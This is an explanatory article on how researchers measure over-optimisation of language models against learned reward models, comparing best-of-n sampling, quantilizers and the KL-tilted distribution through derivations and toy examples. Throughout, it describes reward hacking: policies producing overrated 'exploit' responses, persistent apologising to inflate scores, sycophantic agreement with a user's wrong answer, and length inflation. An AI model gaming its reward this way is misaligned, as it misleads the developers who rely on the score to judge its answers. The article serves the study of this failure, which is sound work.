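# Reference distributions for measuring over-optimisation of language models against learned reward models

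## Over-optimisation and the need for a point of comparison

Developers commonly finish a language model by training it to score well on a learned measure of answer quality. Over-optimisation occurs when that score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. To judge how much of the damage the training caused, researchers compare the trained model with a reference distribution, built from the original model and the same learned measure without further training. Researchers disagree about which of two constructions to use, and some would rather put the effort into independent judgements of the answers.

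### From base model to trained policy

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) after the text so far. Multiply those probabilities along a complete answer and the product is the probability of that answer, so for any one prompt the model amounts to a probability distribution over whole responses. Developers train it first on a large body of text and then, usually, on answers that people wrote. The model at that stage, before any reward enters, is the base model, or p0 for short. (Elsewhere "base model" often means a network fresh from the text-only stage. For a comparison it matters only that reward training has not started.)

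Good answers are expensive to write and much easier to compare. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. To the question of who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the second answer won. Developers collect many verdicts of this kind and fit a reward model to them, generally a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r. The standard fitting rule ties the difference between two scores to the chance that people prefer one answer to the other:

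P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Each label contains very little information. The label in this example records that the Ramaphosa answer was preferred, but not whether the correct name or the polite caveat was the reason.

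The score r is the proxy reward. The true reward, h, is the quality that r should track. Experimenters measure h with human judges or, more cheaply, with a larger "gold" reward model in place of the judges. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out the problem that training optimises the learned score as if it were the goal, although the score is an estimate from a limited set of comparisons.

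Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model. It samples answers, scores them, shifts probability towards the ones that scored well, and repeats. The outcome is the trained policy, π ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, in this case the tokens). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book with the same title as the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and says that it therefore needs regularisation, meaning some force that holds the policy back. The usual force is a penalty on the policy's distance from the base model, and the usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

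KL(π‖p0) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / p0(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the base model's. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If the base model gives two answers 50% each and the policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats, so the order matters.

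Penalised training maximises the average proxy reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust β during a run to hold the divergence near a target. They keep the policy close because the reward model was trained on answers like the base model's, and nobody has checked it on very different ones.

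### Two ways for answers to get worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) established the familiar picture of over-optimisation, in which the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps rising. This happens both under reinforcement learning and when the proxy is only used to select among samples. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports a similar decline in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the data is complete. This common pattern has at least two possible causes, which need different fixes.

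The reward model may be wrong about some responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The policy trained against it apologised persistently and received inflated rewards, and the run collapsed. Errors like this can come from having too little data. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example with three options, one good (true reward 1) and two bad (true reward 0). People compare the good option with the first bad one a thousand times and with the second bad one only once. That single comparison favours the bad option with probability 0.27, and when it does, the standard fit puts that option above the good one by an unlimited margin. A policy optimised far enough against the fitted reward then chooses the bad option, whose true reward is 0.

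High average accuracy in a reward model gives little protection against over-optimisation. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that the harm depends on the model's error on the answers that optimisation selects, and that optimisation favours answers whose scores are too high. The problem grows as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers is no longer a consistent estimate for the updated policy's answers.

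An inaccurate reward model can make true reward rise and then fall, or only fall, even without any training. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, computes an exact example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare, poor and overrated by the proxy. The average true reward starts at 0.3085. Reweighting the base probabilities towards high proxy reward raises it to about 0.666, then lowers it to 0.398 at the strongest setting. Keeping the sample with the highest proxy reward out of n raises it to about 0.680, then lowers it towards 0.100 as n grows. When the proxy instead overrates the output that is already the most common, both methods lower the average true reward from the start.

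The other cause is the training procedure, which can push the policy in directions that the reward does not favour. The clearest evidence comes from a setting without a learned reward model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn mathematics from a rule-based check of the final answer. They see no need for the KL penalty with such a check, since the reward does not lose accuracy as the policy moves. The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to one question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and raises or lowers the answer's probability accordingly. GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the downward push per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens in the same group gets. Over many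 updates, this division makes wrong answers longer, even though the reward does not depend on length. Removing it, along with a second normalisation, stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in several popular open-source versions of PPO, the older standard algorithm.

*Cliff* (2026) disputes this. According to its analysis, GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct answers among the policy's own samples are already longer than the wrong ones, so GRPO amplifies an existing correlation and adds no length bias of its own. The two analyses seem to concern different parts of the update. *Cliff* considers the comparison with the group's average, which is the same for every token of an answer, while Liu, Chen and colleagues object to the later division by length. Even if *Cliff* is right, GRPO would amplify a correlation between length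 and correctness that arose in the samples by chance.

Training can also overshoot in a direction that the reward does favour. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a paper on image generators, considers runs that penalise departure from the latest model rather than the original one. If the reward were fixed and each round reached its exact optimum, the pull towards reward would add up across rounds, and after ten rounds it would be ten times what the stated penalty implies.

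In a real run the two causes are hard to separate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that GRPO training against a reward model doubled the average answer length of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. The paper attributes this to reward hacking under length bias, meaning that long answers earned more reward than they deserved. That may well be right, but GRPO's length division is also a suspected cause, and either could explain the doubling. A variant of the training that rescales the reward to discourage padding raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. The improvement therefore did not require longer answers, but this result does not settle what caused the extra length.

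### What a curve leaves out

A toy example makes the problem exact. Suppose the base model gives four kinds of response to some prompt:

| Kind of response | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Excellent | 4.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 4 | −2 |

The reward model correctly scores 999 in every 1,000 responses from the base model. Across the base model's output, the average proxy reward is 0.352 and the average true reward is 0.346. A random check of 500 responses would miss the exploit about 61% of the time. But the exploit gets the highest proxy reward. A policy that produced only the exploit would have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base model, compared with 3.0 nats for a policy that produced only excellent responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a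 similar small example, with three responses and a "hack" at 2%.

Suppose a policy produces 16.3% exploits after training, and the added exploits have all replaced ordinary responses. Its average proxy reward has risen to 1.000 while its average true reward has fallen to 0.022, which is over-optimisation. Wahi suggests subtracting the base model's own gap between proxy and true reward, so that errors present before training are not attributed to the optimiser. Here that reduces the gap only from 0.978 to 0.972.

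The subtraction measures how much the error grew, but it doesn't identify the cause. In this example the gap always equals six times the share of exploits, so the two averages show only how common exploits have become. The policy may have learned to produce exploits because the reward model scored them highly. Or exploits may happen to be long, and a fault in the update rule favoured long responses regardless of their score. Or the policy may have come across an exploit early, and training kept reinforcing it while excellent responses stayed as rare as before. The falling curve would be the same in each case, but a bad reward model calls for more comparisons, while a bad update rule calls for checking the training code.

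A reference distribution shows what selecting for the same reward does without training. One such reference is built by drawing four responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. The kept responses have an average proxy reward of 0.953, close to the trained policy's, but only 0.4% of them are exploits and their average true reward is 0.929. Since they were selected with the same faulty reward model, its faults alone did not force so large a loss at this level of proxy reward, which suggests that the training contributed. If the kept responses had been as bad as the policy's, the reward model's faults would have been enough to explain the loss. Other ways of selecting on the same reward let more exploits through, so the size of the discrepancy depends on the choice of reference.

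### What "calibrated" could mean

A reference can be calibrated in several senses. One is that responses presented as draws from a distribution actually follow it. Meeting this requirement takes only four draws and a comparison for the best of four, but it can be a serious computational problem for a distribution that exists only as a formula.

A reference should also have been optimised about as hard as the policy, since the best of four samples is a poor comparison for a policy trained for weeks. There is no agreed unit for measuring this. KL divergence is the obvious candidate, but Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting reward. Their two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score. In the toy example, the two measures give similar results. The trained policy lies 0.69 nats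 from the base model, and its nearest match is the best of four by proxy reward and the best of five by KL divergence.

A gap between policy and reference is also easier to use if it measures something definite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) derives such a meaning for the tilted distribution, which is the base distribution reweighted by exponentiated proxy reward. A policy's shortfall on the penalised objective equals β times its KL divergence from this distribution. A reference can meet one of these three requirements and fail another. For example, best-of-four samples can be drawn perfectly but still be a poor comparison for a policy trained much further. All three requirements are separate from the calibration of the reward model, which concerns whether its scores translate into the right preference probabilities.

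Some favour best-of-n as the reference because anyone who can sample the base model and score the results can draw from it exactly. Others prefer the tilted distribution because it is the optimum of KL-penalised training, so a policy's distance from it measures how far training fell short of that optimum. Those who would rather use independent labels object that both references inherit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for held-out human judgements of the final system, however high its reward-model score.

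## The case for best-of-n samples

Best-of-n sampling has few requirements. It draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. Repeating this with fresh draws gives independent samples from exactly the intended distribution. The method has no optimiser that could be misconfigured, which is a clear advantage in a reference meant to expose faults in training. It also doesn't need the base model's probabilities, so it works through an interface that returns only text.

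Best-of-n also doesn't depend on the units of the reward. It uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score doesn't change which sample is selected. Gao and colleagues rescaled their reward models after running their experiments, and they note that this has no effect on best-of-n. Two reward models with different scales can therefore be tested in the same way at the same n.

### From ranks to probabilities

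Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same proxy reward. For any response y, let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between them is p0(y), the base probability of y itself. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The best draw is y when the first of these events happens and the second does not, so its probability under best-of-n is

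pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

This derivation comes from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The same expression works for groups of equally scored responses, such as the four kinds of response in the toy example. For n = 16 it gives:

| Kind of response | Base probability | Best-of-16 probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0.3% | 0.005 |
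| Good | 25% | 43.7% | 1.75 |
| Excellent | 4.9% | 54.4% | 11.1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 1.6% | 15.9 |

The average proxy reward rises from 0.352 to 1.59, and the average true reward rises from 0.346 to 1.49. Exploits become almost sixteen times as common, but they are still too rare to lower the average true reward much.

Sixteen is also the highest possible value for any ratio in the table. Best-of-n can only select a response that the base model produced, and the chance that a response appears at least once in n samples is at most n times its probability under the base model. So best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely, however badly the reward model misjudges it. The same limit applies to any set of responses. If 1 in 10,000 base model answers contains dangerous instructions, at most 16 in 10,000 best-of-16 answers do.

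Training gives no comparable guarantee. The trained policy in the toy example produced 16.3% exploits, which is 163 times the base rate, so best-of-n sampling with n below 163 could not have produced that many. The policy's KL divergence of 0.69 nats does not reveal this increase, because the divergence is an average over the policy's outputs and exploits are a minority of them.

However, how reassuring the cap is depends on the base model. If 5% of base answers share a fault and the reward model ranks those answers above all others, 56% of best-of-16 answers will have the fault.

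### The formula for the KL divergence

If no probability ratio exceeds n, the KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed log n. A sharper figure has been in use for years:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see where it comes from, lay the base responses along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, and give each one a stretch as long as its base probability. Drawing from the base model then amounts to picking a point on the line at random. Best-of-n amounts to picking n points and keeping the one furthest to the right. The position v of that point has density nvⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. If every response occupies a tiny stretch of the line, nvⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio between a response's best-of-n probability and its base probability. The KL divergence is the average log of that ratio:

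∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ log(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = log n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ log v dv

The last integral equals −1/n, which gives the formula.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound, although Gao and colleagues, like many others, treated it as exact. A real response occupies an interval of v with positive length, and its probability ratio is the average of nvⁿ⁻¹ over that interval. Replacing a varying ratio with its average cannot raise the KL divergence. The bound holds for each prompt, so it also holds for the average over prompts.

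In the toy example the formula gives 1.84 nats for best-of-16, while the actual divergence is 1.58. Nearly all of the difference comes from the good responses, which fill a quarter of the line. They all score 1, so best-of-16 makes each of them 1.75 times as likely. The integral treats them as if the reward ranked them among themselves, which would make those at the top of the stretch 7.4 times as likely and those at the bottom only 0.08 times as likely.

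The error can be much larger. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with only two responses, equally probable, one of which scores higher. As n grows, the best-of-n distribution converges on the better response, which puts it at most log 2 (0.69 nats) from the base model, but the formula grows without limit. In general, the formula is badly wrong once n times the base probability of the top-scoring response is well above 1, because best-of-n then usually returns that response already and more samples barely change the distribution.

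For long free-form answers with distinct scores, the formula is very accurate. If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overshoots the true value by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 405 and δ at one in a billion, this bound is about 0.0003 nats. Long answers easily meet this condition because their probabilities are products over hundreds of tokens.

It is less safe to assume that scores are distinct. A model judge that gives whole marks out of ten creates ties even among answers that are each very improbable. If such a judge gives full marks to 10% of base answers, and the experimenter breaks ties at random, the divergence cannot exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats, whereas the formula would give 5.0 nats at n = 405.

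This matters when an experimenter chooses n to match a trained policy. In the toy example, a policy 1.58 nats from the base model should be compared with best-of-16, but the formula would select best-of-12, which is under less optimisation pressure than the policy. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of reward against KL divergence drawn with the formula overstate best-of-n's distance from the base model, so its true trade-off is at least as good as reported.

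### A better estimate

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that uses the base probability of the response that best-of-n kept. Calling that probability ε, the estimate is

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × log([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The second part is the exact contribution of a top-scoring response with base probability ε. The first part is the old integral, taken only over the rest of the line. When ε is far below 1/n, the expression is close to the old formula. When nε is large, it levels off at log(1/ε), as the true divergence does. Experimenters average the expression over many kept responses.

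In the toy example, treating each kind as a single response gives an average of 1.61 nats for best-of-16. This is much closer to the true value of 1.58 than the formula's 1.84 is.

The estimator also followed the exact divergence closely in the paper's small constructed examples. Beirami and colleagues then tried it on four hand-picked prompts with Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. For "What is the capital of France?", where a few short answers take most of the probability, the old formula was already loose at n of about 20, while the new estimate stayed close to a tighter upper bound. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true divergence. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random trials are consistent with the conjecture.

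The estimate can be noisy when a rare high-scoring response turns up in some batches but not others. It also assumes that different responses get different scores. With the ten-mark judge, ε should be the share of base answers that earn the same mark, not the probability of the individual answer, which would be far too small.

### The whole curve from one batch

Researchers usually want to know how true reward changes as n grows. Running a separate experiment for each n would be wasteful, because each best-of-64 result would use 64 responses that would not count towards best-of-32. Nakano and colleagues solved this in an appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a language model that answers questions using web searches.

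Their method draws one batch of N responses to a prompt, scores them with the proxy, and sorts them from lowest to highest. Any n of the N responses form a valid best-of-n trial, so the estimator averages over every possible subset of size n. There is no need to list the subsets. The response at rank i wins when the subset includes it and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

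C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of true reward at n is the weighted average of the true rewards. It is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over batches. A batch of four responses gives these weights:

| | Lowest score | Second | Third | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Best of 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
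| Best of 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Best of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four true-reward labels give four points on the curve. At the right-hand end, the estimate for each prompt comes from a single response, so that point is reliable only with many prompts.

The weights also show which responses are worth labelling. With 1,000 responses and n = 100, the top 50 carry more than 99% of the weight, so someone interested only in strong selection could have people judge those 50 and leave the other 950 unlabelled.

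*WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the data, in place of the true reward. The first model chose the answers and the second scored them. The resulting predictions agreed well with human preferences up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too optimistic at some larger n, because selection would eventually exploit errors that the two reward models shared. The estimator is sound for any measure of quality, but it doesn't correct errors in that measure.

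### Keeping the top fraction

Best-of-n closely resembles quantilizers, which predate its use with modern language models. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper on AI agents in general. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer takes a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. Taylor worried that an agent that maximises an incomplete utility function will find strange shortcuts that people rarely take.

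Choosing from the top fraction q multiplies the probability of every eligible response by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. Because the ratio is the same for every eligible response, the KL divergence from the base distribution is log(1/q). The cap on the ratio also limits expected harm. If each action does a hidden amount of harm that is never negative, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most ten times the base distribution's average harm. The same bound holds for best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q.

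Taylor proved that no other strategy with the same limit on cost does better. The post *when to use quantilization* gives an intuitive reason to assume that the hidden costs are small under the base distribution. People may forget to penalise some failures in a reward function, but they are unlikely to forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The post adds that nobody could guarantee good performance without some assumption of this kind.

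In the toy example, the top 5% of base responses contains all the excellent responses and all the exploits. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 therefore produces 98% excellent responses and 2% exploits, for an average proxy reward of 2.04 and an average true reward of 1.92. Best-of-20 can also raise a response's probability by at most a factor of 20, but it averages only 1.68 on proxy reward and 1.56 on true reward. The quantilizer multiplies the probability of every response above its threshold by 20, whereas best-of-20 comes near that factor only for the rare exploits. But the quantilizer moves further from the base model, 3.0 nats compared with 1.8 for best-of-20.

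At equal KL divergence, best-of-n has a higher win rate than the threshold method, or quantilizer. The win rate is the chance that a method's answer outscores a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counted as half. For best-of-n it is at most n/(n + 1), because one extra base sample has a one in n + 1 chance of being the best. Beirami and colleagues give a win rate of 1 − q/2 for the quantilizer. With many distinct responses, best-of-16 wins 94.1% of the time at 1.84 nats, and a quantilizer at the same divergence wins 92.0%. But the quantilizer needs fewer draws if the experimenter knows the threshold. Drawing until a response reaches it takes 6.3 draws on average at that divergence, instead of 16. The number of draws also gives an unbiased estimate of the quantilizer's KL divergence. If the twentieth draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/19, or 3.5 nats.

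Best-of-n is usually a more convenient reference distribution than a quantilizer, which needs a threshold that would have to change with the prompt. According to MIRI, quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### A current use

Best-of-n is still a standard way to compare reward models, because it can test how well each one performs under selection without a training run, which might fail for unrelated reasons. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) used it to test a new design in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a dense set of internal features, which can include length or formatting. Their design builds the score from a small number of non-negative factors, each with a non-negative weight, and pushes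 most of them towards zero. This is meant to remove features that merely correlate with good answers.

The test used 1,000 prompts and two small open models from Google, Gemma-2B-it and Gemma-2-2B-it. Duan and colleagues trained every proxy reward model on the same 40,000 comparisons. They varied n from 1 to 405, which the standard formula converts to a KL divergence between 0 and 5 nats. Each proxy selected the response it scored highest among the n, and a larger gold reward model based on Mistral-7B then scored the selected responses.

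On Gemma-2-2B-it, all the proxy scores rose as n increased, and the ordinary reward model's rose the most. Yet the responses selected with that model received the lowest gold scores, and those selected with the new design received the highest. Duan and colleagues conclude that selection exploited the ordinary reward model and that the new one stayed aligned with the gold scores.

The ranking of the picks is the persuasive part of this result, because the proxies faced the same selection pressure at each n and any looseness in the KL formula barely affects the comparison. The steeper rise of the ordinary model's own score is weaker evidence, since different reward models may not use the same units. The gold model is a more serious weakness. Its name indicates that it was trained on data from Unified-Feedback, which also supplied the proxies' comparisons, so a bias in that collection could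 affect both. Duan and colleagues collected some human judgements, but those concerned a policy trained with reinforcement learning, not the best-of-n picks.

### The price of distance

At n = 405 the Gemma test required up to 405,000 responses for each base model, and it reached only 5 nats. For large n the formula is close to log n − 1, so reaching a given divergence takes about e^(KL + 1) samples per prompt, and each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by 2.7. Gao and colleagues got to about 6 nats with n = 1,000. They ran one experiment with n = 60,000, which reached about 10 nats, to check that their fitted curve held at higher divergence. Reaching 20 nats would take 1.3 billion samples per prompt. Reinforcement learning does not have this problem, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it used far more KL divergence than best-of-n did.

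One way to reduce the compute is to select in stages. Mudgal and colleagues generate a block of tokens n times, keep the best block, and continue from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence of this method is at most the number of blocks times the usual formula. With ten blocks and n = 16, the divergence from the base model could therefore reach about 18 nats, for roughly the compute needed to generate 16 full answers. But the reward model must then score unfinished answers, and doing that well means predicting the score of the finished answer, which usually takes another trained model. The cap of n also applies to each block separately, so over ten blocks it grows to 16¹⁰, or about a trillion, which is too high to offer much protection.

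Ordinary best-of-n keeps its cap, but the cap also limits what we can learn from it. Suppose the base model would give a certain response once in ten billion tries, and training has made that response common. No batch of practical size is likely to contain it, so we cannot use best-of-n to tell whether selection on the proxy reward alone would have favoured it.

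## The case for the tilted distribution

Unlike best-of-n, the tilted distribution has no fixed cap on how much more likely a response can become. It multiplies each response's base probability by exp(λ r) and divides by Z, so that the probabilities sum to one:

p*(y) = p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z

The argument for using the tilted distribution p* as a reference is that it is the optimum of the KL-penalised training objective. A perfectly trained policy would equal p* and so reproduce any harm caused by the reward model's errors. Best-of-n is not the optimum of that objective, so a policy can differ from best-of-n even when training has succeeded.

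### The optimum of penalised training

Writing λ for 1/β, penalised training maximises

J(π) = E[r] − KL(π‖p0)/λ

where E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy's responses. To find the maximum, take the logarithm of the formula for p* and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = (1/λ) [log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + log Z]

Now put this expression in place of r in the objective. The base probabilities cancel:

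J(π) = (1/λ) Σ π(y) [log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + log Z − log(π(y)/p0(y))]

J(π) = (log Z)/λ − KL(π‖p*)/λ

The first term depends on the base model, the reward and λ, but not on the policy. So the only way to raise J is to reduce the KL divergence from p*. That divergence can't go below zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) has a short proof. Let g be the ratio π/p*. The divergence is the average of g log g − g + 1 under p*, and this expression is zero at g = 1 and positive everywhere else. The maximum is therefore at π = p* and nowhere else. Its value is (log Z)/λ, and any other policy falls short of it by

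J(p*) − J(π) = KL(π‖p*)/λ

*EXACT* (2026) finds the same optimum by setting the derivative of the objective to zero under the constraint that probabilities sum to one. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one solution. This method is more familiar but doesn't give the size of the shortfall.

The toy example shows why no distribution beats p*. At λ = 1, excellent responses are 4.11 times as likely as under the base model, and their reward minus the log of that ratio is 2 − 1.414 = 0.586. Exploits are 30.4 times as likely, and the same calculation gives 4 − 3.414 = 0.586. Ordinary and good responses also give 0.586, which is log Z. Because every kind of response has the same reward net of the penalty, moving probability from one kind to another gains nothing.

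### A decline that needs no optimiser

Here is the toy example at two strengths:

| | Base model | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 39.0% | 8.5% |
| Good | 25% | 37.8% | 22.5% |
| Excellent | 4.9% | 20.2% | 32.6% |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 3.0% | 36.3% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.35 | 0.90 | 2.33 |
| Average true reward | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| KL from the base model (nats) | 0 | 0.32 | 2.56 |

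True reward peaks at 0.76 when λ is about 1.26. By λ = 3 it has dropped to −1.49, and 86% of responses are exploits. As in Wahi's example, the decline occurs without any training, so the reward model causes this part of over-optimisation, and even a perfect optimiser would reproduce it.

The same thing happens with a real model's probabilities. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3.8-27B answer 58 trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. They allowed only two outputs, the correct answer and the user's, so that they could compute the tilt exactly. The proxy reward came from a judge prompted to favour agreement with the user. The wrong answer's average probability was 3.1% under the base model and 37.7% under the tilt at λ = 4. Because the tilt was computed exactly, no training fault can have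 contributed to this increase. The judge was sycophantic by design, though, so the size of the increase is little guide to how ordinary reward models behave.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a simplified case, which shows that bad outputs can become common under the tilt even when they are rare under the base model. In this case, the base model produces bad outputs with probability ε, and the proxy scores them γ higher than good ones. Under the tilt, the odds of a bad output are ε exp(λγ)/(1 − ε), so half of the outputs are bad when λγ = log((1 − ε)/ε). With ε at 0.1% and γ at 1, that happens at λ = 6.9. Making bad outputs ten times rarer cuts the proxy's mean squared error on base samples tenfold, but half of the outputs under the tilt are still bad at λ = 9.2.

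The identity also quantifies the effect of the reward model's errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues define regret as how far the proxy's tilt falls below the best achievable value of J when J uses the true reward. By the shortfall identity, this equals the KL divergence from the proxy's tilt to the true reward's tilt, divided by λ. In the toy example, regret is 0.15 at λ = 1 and 1.95 at λ = 2, so doubling λ makes the regret from the same errors about thirteen times as large. Computing regret requires true rewards, though, which a real experiment has for few responses, if any.

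### What training added

Suppose the developers in the toy example trained their policy, with its 16.3% exploits, at λ = 1. The policy then scores J = 1.000 − 0.689 = 0.311, while the optimum is log Z = 0.586, so the shortfall is 0.274. The target distribution contains 3.0% exploits, so about three percentage points of the policy's exploits come from the reward model and the chosen penalty, and the other thirteen come from training. The base model scores 0.352, so training lowered the objective it was meant to maximise.

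If the developers had used λ = 2, the diagnosis for the same policy would be different. The target would contain 36% exploits, more than twice as many as the policy produces, so training the policy more successfully would have produced more exploits. The policy would still fall short of the target by 0.397, mainly because more than half of its responses are ordinary, compared with only 8.5% of the target's.

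Experimenters can easily estimate J(π) by sampling responses from the policy, subtracting from each score the log ratio of the policy's probability to the base model's, divided by λ, and averaging the results. But the shortfall also depends on J(p*), which requires log Z, and that is much harder to estimate. Z is an average over base responses, and rare high-scoring responses contribute much of its value. At λ = 2, exploits make up 0.1% of base responses but contribute 36% of Z. A batch of 500 base responses will probably contain no exploits, and batches without any give an average estimate of 5.2 for Z, when the true value is 8.2. The policy's shortfall would then appear to be 0.17 instead of 0.40. Z also differs between prompts, so experimenters have to estimate it for each one.

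Log Z cancels when one policy's J is subtracted from another's, so experimenters can rank the checkpoints of a run by their distance from p* without knowing log Z or any of the distances. The finding that the toy policy did worse than its base model at λ = 1 needed only this kind of comparison.

A small shortfall doesn't prove that a policy has kept the target's variety. The divergence averages over the policy's own responses, and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) points out that this order penalises a policy for putting probability where the target has little. The opposite order penalises it for failing to cover what the target contains. Suppose a policy matches the λ = 1 target except that it never gives an excellent response. Its divergence from the target is 0.225 nats, less than the toy policy's 0.274, even though excellent responses make up a fifth of what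 it should produce. In the opposite order the divergence is infinite.

### The base model as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives the tilted distribution in another way. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution and updates it using evidence. The paper treats the base model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

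They assume that no reward exceeds zero. This costs nothing when rewards have an upper limit, since subtracting a constant from every score leaves p* unchanged. Then exp(λ r(y)) lies between 0 and 1, and they treat it as the probability that response y counts as optimal. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of responses, given that they are optimal:

p(y | optimal) = p0(y) exp(λ r(y)) / P(optimal)

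This distribution is p*, and Z is the probability that a random base response counts as optimal. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive and λ = 1, then p* is the base model's output conditioned on being inoffensive. In the toy example, subtracting 4 from every score makes the maximum zero. At λ = 1, an exploit always passes, an ordinary response passes 1.8% of the time, and a random base response passes 3.3% of the time. At λ = 2, only 0.28% of base responses pass.

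For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit is that defining the target becomes a separate problem from approximating it. The target may not capture what people want, as with the 36% of exploits at λ = 2, or the approximation may be poor, as with the thirteen extra points of exploits at λ = 1. Both failures can contribute to a fall in true reward, and a reference drawn from p* can separate their effects. A reader of the forum version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, asked whether researchers should then put most of their effort into the target and less into guarantees about the approximation. In the toy example, that would be good advice at λ = 2 but bad advice at λ = 1, where the target is much better than the trained policy.

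A gap can also remain when nothing has gone wrong in training. Korbak and colleagues note that p* may lie outside the set of distributions that a language model of the given kind can represent. Some of the gap would then persist however long training continued.

The Bayesian reading also explains why the target keeps some variety. Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response, and Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be true even of a perfect reward. Under the tilted distribution, by contrast, two responses with the same reward keep the probability ratio they had under the base model, as Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) point out in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*. If the base model gives one correct proof three times as often as another with equal reward, so does p*. Checking a trained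 policy against this ratio requires neither log Z nor λ, because both cancel.

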